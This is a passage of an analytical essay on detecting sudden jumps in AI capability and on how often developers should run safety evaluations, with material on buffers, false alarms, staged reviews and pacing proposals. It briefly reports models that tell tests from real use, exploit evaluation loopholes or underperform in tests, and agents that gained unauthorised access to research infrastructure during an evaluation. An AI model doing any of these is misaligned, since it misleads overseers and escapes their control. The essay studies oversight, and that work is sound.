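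False alarms are also a problem. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have a critical transition. The method also needs a lot of data. In one calculation in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, detecting a rise in variance takes 50 years of measurements, and detecting a rise in correlation at the same stage takes about 75. Closer to the tipping point, a random disturbance would on average tip the system before researchers had collected enough data.

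The theory of critical slowing down does not fit most of the plateaus in this comparison. When conditions are constant, a population finds a rare exit by chance, so there is no reason to expect a slowdown beforehand. A network near a saddle point is already unstable in at least one direction, so small deviations in that direction grow instead of dying out. Critical slowing down would be more plausible if a developer gradually changed the training data or another setting until the network's current solution stopped being stable.

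Slowing near a critical value may explain the plateau in grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simple classifier with a memorising solution and a generalising one. Which of the two is stable switches at a critical value of one setting. Near that value, the classifier can stay close to the memorising solution for an arbitrarily long time. The slowness shows that the setting is near its critical value, but not that the classifier is about to generalise.

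### Related measures in training

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, used a different measure, spectral entropy, which describes how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over different directions. They compared its behaviour to critical slowing down. Spectral entropy fell before generalisation in all 10 of their main runs on modular addition, and they used its distance from a critical value to estimate how many steps remained.

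The reported average lead of about 12,000 steps is less impressive than it sounds. It is counted from the first moment when the forecast was within 20 percent of the correct time, which nobody could have identified during the run. The networks generalised after 14,360 steps on average, so guessing that number at the start would have been within 20 percent for any run that took between about 12,000 and 18,000 steps. The forecast for an individual run was uncertain by about 6,000 steps either way. Spectral entropy also fell in simpler networks that never generalised.

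In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured how much the order of two training updates affected the resulting weights. If updating on batch A and then B gives different weights than B and then A, the slope of the loss must change from place to place. On a task of translating commands into actions, the difference between the two sets of weights rose sharply before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked.

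The signal was not much help in predicting when generalisation would occur, though. In three runs with the same learning rate, it appeared at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500, but generalisation followed after another 800, 2,500 and 14,500 steps. False alarms are also a real risk. The signal required a tenfold rise in the underlying measure and a minimum absolute value, and in Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the measure rose 30- to 50-fold even in networks that did not grok.

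### From training steps to days

Truong and colleagues report a lead of 12,000 steps, which lasted at most a few minutes because a whole run took about 5.3 minutes. Frontier training runs last much longer, but a lead of many steps can still be short in calendar time.

Suppose that Howe's proportional rule applied to a 90-day pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that it does:

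| When the ability appears | Warning |
|---|---|
| After about an hour, like induction heads | 10 minutes |
| After 10 days | 1.6 days |
| After 45 days | 7 days |
| After 90 days | 14 days |

The useful warning is shorter still if the developer checks the signal only once a day or needs time to investigate it. Fine-tuning could give much more warning. If a developer's largest training runs used four times as much compute each year, a 4.3-fold lead in compute would give about a year of warning, and a 1.9-fold lead about five and a half months. Faster growth in compute would shorten both.

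Developers can pause a training run, but not a lake or a wild population. If a monitor pauses training automatically, ten minutes of warning can give them as much time as they need. But false alarms then disrupt training. With 20 independent monitors, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per run, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will halt the run unnecessarily.

### Abilities nobody is looking for

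Both fine-tuning and Howe's method require someone to name the ability in advance, because fine-tuning needs examples of the task and a precursor is useful only if researchers know what it leads to.

General measures such as spectral entropy may show that a network is reorganising, but not which skill it is about to gain. In a large model that is learning many things at once, some part of the network may always be reorganising.

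Researchers can search for unexpected abilities after a model has learned them. Barez and colleagues describe a method called POLCA, which groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways. It can reveal concepts that a model learned abruptly, even when the overall loss stayed smooth and no existing test covered them. Researchers still have to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

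## Safety evaluations at fixed intervals

Developers mostly test models for dangerous abilities at set points rather than forecasting when those abilities will arrive. Several have published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes these frameworks as naming dangerous abilities in advance and setting out how and when the company will test for them. Testing at set points works well if models improve steadily, but if they improve in jumps, a model can go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

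### How companies have scheduled tests

The first frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that doubles its compute and finds an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for tests at every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

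How often such a rule leads to a test depends on how fast effective compute grows:

| Rule | Time between tests if effective compute grows 4 times a year | If it grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling (OpenAI, 2023) | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Every fourfold increase (Anthropic, 2023) | 12 months | 7.2 months |
| Every sixfold increase (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 15.5 months | 9.3 months |

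Later versions relied less on fixed multiples. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave no number, but alert thresholds were to be low enough to trigger before a model could reach a dangerous level between tests. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 introduced risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) ties reviews to how the company uses a model, with one before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

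Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, mostly without legal obligation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more formal but also voluntary. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting one of the most capable models on the market, and lighter tests at trigger points throughout its life. They choose and justify these points themselves, and may base them on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or access to new tools. The Code sets no single testing interval, but signatories send regulators an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment.

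### How far a model can move between tests

Suppose a company acts when a model's score reaches a certain level. The safety buffer, B, is the distance from that level to the one judged dangerous. In the worst case, a model scores just below the action level at one test. Before the next test, a time Δ later, steady growth at rate g adds gΔ and a jump adds up to J. The model is sure to be below the dangerous level at the next test only if

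gΔ + J ≤ B

This assumes at most one jump per interval, an accurate test and an immediate response. Any time spent testing and responding adds to Δ. Any error that underestimates a model's capability also uses up part of the buffer.

Shorter intervals reduce gΔ but not J, so if J is larger than B, even very frequent tests are not enough. So it matters whether Anthropic's recent progress was a 5.8-point jump above its old trend of 13.6 index points a year or a change to a faster trend. METR's graph has a later trend of 29 points a year, as dprkay notes. Combining a jump with a faster trend, as dprkay does, implies about 22 points a year.

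The three readings require different buffers, in index points:

| Interval | Old trend plus a 5.8-point jump | Faster trend, no jump | 5.8-point jump plus a moderately faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19.4 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| 6 months | 12.6 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| 3 months | 9.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| 1 month | 6.9 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

The trend break requires the largest buffer with annual tests and by far the smallest with monthly tests, because testing more often divides a steep rise into smaller steps but cannot divide an instantaneous jump. A buffer of 10 points would allow quarterly testing in the first two cases, but in the third the tests could be at most 2.3 months apart.

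J is best understood as the largest gain possible within the shortest practical interval between tests. If a score climbs steadily by 80 points in two days, it rises by only 10 points between tests run every six hours.

Past jumps are a weak guide to J. If all jumps come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one is larger than all of the previous n is 1/(n + 1), or 20 percent after four jumps. A company also needs a separate estimate of J for each skill it is worried about, since a general index can hide a jump in one of them.

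### Jumps at random times

If jumps arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one between two tests is

1 − e^(−λΔ)

If jumps occur at random, at a constant average rate of one every two years, the chance of at least one jump between six-monthly tests is 22 percent. With monthly tests, the chance falls to 4 percent per interval, but there are six times as many intervals, so the expected number of jumps per year is the same. More frequent testing helps because each jump stays undetected for less time.

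A jump at a random point in an interval goes unseen for Δ/2 on average, plus the time the testing takes. If testing takes three weeks, the figures are:

| Interval | Chance of a jump between tests | Average time until the result | Longest time until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 16 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 3 months | 12% | 9.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 1 month | 4% | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
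| 1 week | 1% | 3.5 weeks | 4 weeks |

Once tests are monthly, most of the delay comes from the testing itself, so speeding up the tests helps more than running them more often. But some of the most informative tests are slow. The Frontier Model Forum describes trials in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. A company could run automated tests every week and hold such a trial only when the automated results change. This works only if the automated tests are sensitive enough to detect the change.

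### Calendar, compute or loss

Six months can cover very different amounts of progress. At the slopes that Cotra and colleagues fitted to OpenAI's data, pretraining loss fell by about 0.011 every six months before February 2026 and by 0.078 afterwards. The second drop is larger than the one from 0.76 to 0.70, the range where Pachocki expects abilities he cannot yet name. A six-month schedule that was cautious in 2025 could therefore miss that whole range in 2026. Testing whenever the loss fell by 0.02 would have meant a test about every 11 months before the break and every 47 days after it.

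A rule based on loss adapts to the pace of pretraining but misses gains from reinforcement learning. For example, it would not have triggered a test between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. This gap is serious because, according to Bengio and colleagues, techniques applied after initial training account for a growing share of improvements.

Rules based on raw compute also miss gains from better algorithms. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Effective compute corrects for efficiency but has to be estimated, and an estimate based on pretraining loss misses gains from reinforcement learning too.

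A model can also become more useful after training has ended. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for models with and without optimised prompts, tools and supporting software, because these raise scores on the same tasks. Better tools change neither the training compute nor the loss, so rules based only on those measures would not lead to a new test. A calendar rule would, as would a rule that treats new tools as a trigger. The simplest solution is to combine the rules and test at whichever trigger comes first. This requires more tests when progress is fast, but old results also go out of date sooner then.

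A better schedule does not help if the test result is wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Pachocki expects awareness of tests to increase further as loss falls. A model that performs worse in tests than in real use could appear to have plateaued while its abilities grow.

### Checkpoints and graded tests

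Testing checkpoints during training splits the large gap between two finished models into smaller ones. In a 90-day run with a test every 10 days, a breakout would go unseen for at most 10 days plus the testing time. This seems worthwhile because developers can't always predict what a run will produce. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. However, a checkpoint from pretraining has had no reinforcement learning and may perform far below its potential. Testers would have to fine-tune it briefly first, which adds cost and still may not reveal everything that longer training would.

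Tests that give partial credit can reveal gradual progress behind an apparent jump in capability. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and any mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, but completes four steps on average. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time and completes 12 steps on average. A pass-or-fail test would probably record no successes at 80 percent, but counting completed steps would show progress long before success became common.

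METR's time horizons are graded in this way. Understanding AI gives them as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. On a single two-hour task, the first three models would probably have failed and GPT-5 would have succeeded. The time horizons grew by factors of 8, 10 and 4.5, which is fast, but a forecaster could extrapolate from them. Anthropic likewise used an index built from many benchmarks in its framework tests of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

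Graded tests stop working once models reach the top of the scale. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some limit. A model's failure on a test can support that claim, but a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. That would keep the test difficult, but failing to solve an open math problem is weak evidence about whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

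Precursor monitoring could cover some of the time between tests. Its accuracy is known only for simple abilities in very small networks, so using it to add tests is safer than using it to skip them.

### Larger buffers and false alarms

A larger buffer protects against jumps that no practical schedule can catch, but it also makes the company restrict its model earlier. For testing every six months, the first column of the table of buffers lists 12.6 points. The trend rises 13.6 points a year, so the company would have to act about 11 months before the trend reached the dangerous level. If no jump came, the company would have spent those months restricting a model that was not yet dangerous.

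Companies sometimes accept the drawbacks of a larger buffer and add safeguards before a danger is proven. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach is easier to justify when the safeguards affect only a few requests than when they would keep the whole model off the market.

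Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each round has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 10 percent with two rounds, 46 percent with twelve and 93 percent with weekly testing. A company that halts training at every alarm would soon be tempted to raise the threshold, which shrinks the buffer.

Confirming each alarm with a second, independent test would lower the yearly chance of at least one false alarm under monthly testing from 46 to 3 percent. Repeating the same test would not help much if the error comes from a flaw in its design. Because the second test takes time, a reasonable compromise is to restrict use of the model until the test is finished and halt it fully only if the alarm is confirmed.

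### Staged use and waiting periods

Reviews between stages handle large jumps better than reviews at fixed intervals. However much a model's capabilities have jumped, testers can stop it before more people use it, if they recognise the danger. OpenAI's two reviews give testers two chances to do so. If each review catches 80 percent of dangerous models and their errors are independent, 4 percent of dangerous models get through. If both reviews rely on the same tests, close to 20 percent could get through.

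Harm can also occur within a stage. According to an OpenAI report that dprkay links to, on 19 July 2026 agents gained unauthorised access to the company's own research infrastructure during an evaluation. A review before release would have come too late to prevent this. Tests therefore need strong containment, especially when a model's capabilities may have jumped since the last round.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), commits the company, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. The aim is to keep AI from speeding up its own development faster than people can oversee it. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law.

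Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In his hypothetical, AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, so the waits add up to 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. This is a strong objection to the wait as a way of slowing progress. The wait is more useful as time for testing, since 14 days is long enough for automated tests, though not for the three-week round assumed above. The wait also begins only after training and applies only to capabilities research, so it does not protect against other uses of the model.

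Pausing training gives testers more time but does not necessarily stop progress. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination, and favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

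A pause that applies only to large training runs could also make the next jump larger. If researchers keep finding better methods during the pause, the first large run afterwards can use all of them at once, as probably happened when OpenAI's plateau in pretraining loss ended. To limit the jump, a company could resume with smaller runs and test each one before starting the next. This would take somewhat longer, but it would spread the accumulated improvements over several runs.

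### Shared limits on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This would replace a fixed testing date with a condition and might offer some protection against abilities nobody has named. Pachocki admits that developers may not be testing for the abilities he expects next.

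A common limit requires companies to report comparable loss figures. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.76 and about 0.58. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

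Gaming may be harder to prevent. In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily worsen a model's loss with little effect on the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the measure would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate. An outside auditor with access to the training run could make such sabotage riskier for a company, but a published number could not.

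Kaplan welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But he argues that a complete scheme would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a limit. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's concerns. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time below the limit to find better training methods, creating the same build-up of unused research that can make a pause end in a jump. Stein-Perlman therefore prefers caps on compute or, failing that, mandatory delays before deployment.

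Loss would be more useful alongside measures of what companies do with their models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A rising share of research done by AI could be an early sign of faster growth, before the next model exists, and would be a reason to shorten the testing interval.

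Voluntary limits are fragile because a company that stops at one may lose ground to a competitor that does not. Pachocki wants to turn company frameworks into widely mandated safety bars, enforced by independent auditors, governments or international bodies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, including testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. Such evaluators could follow a model from one checkpoint to the next, and Anthropic plans to admit them from several organisations.
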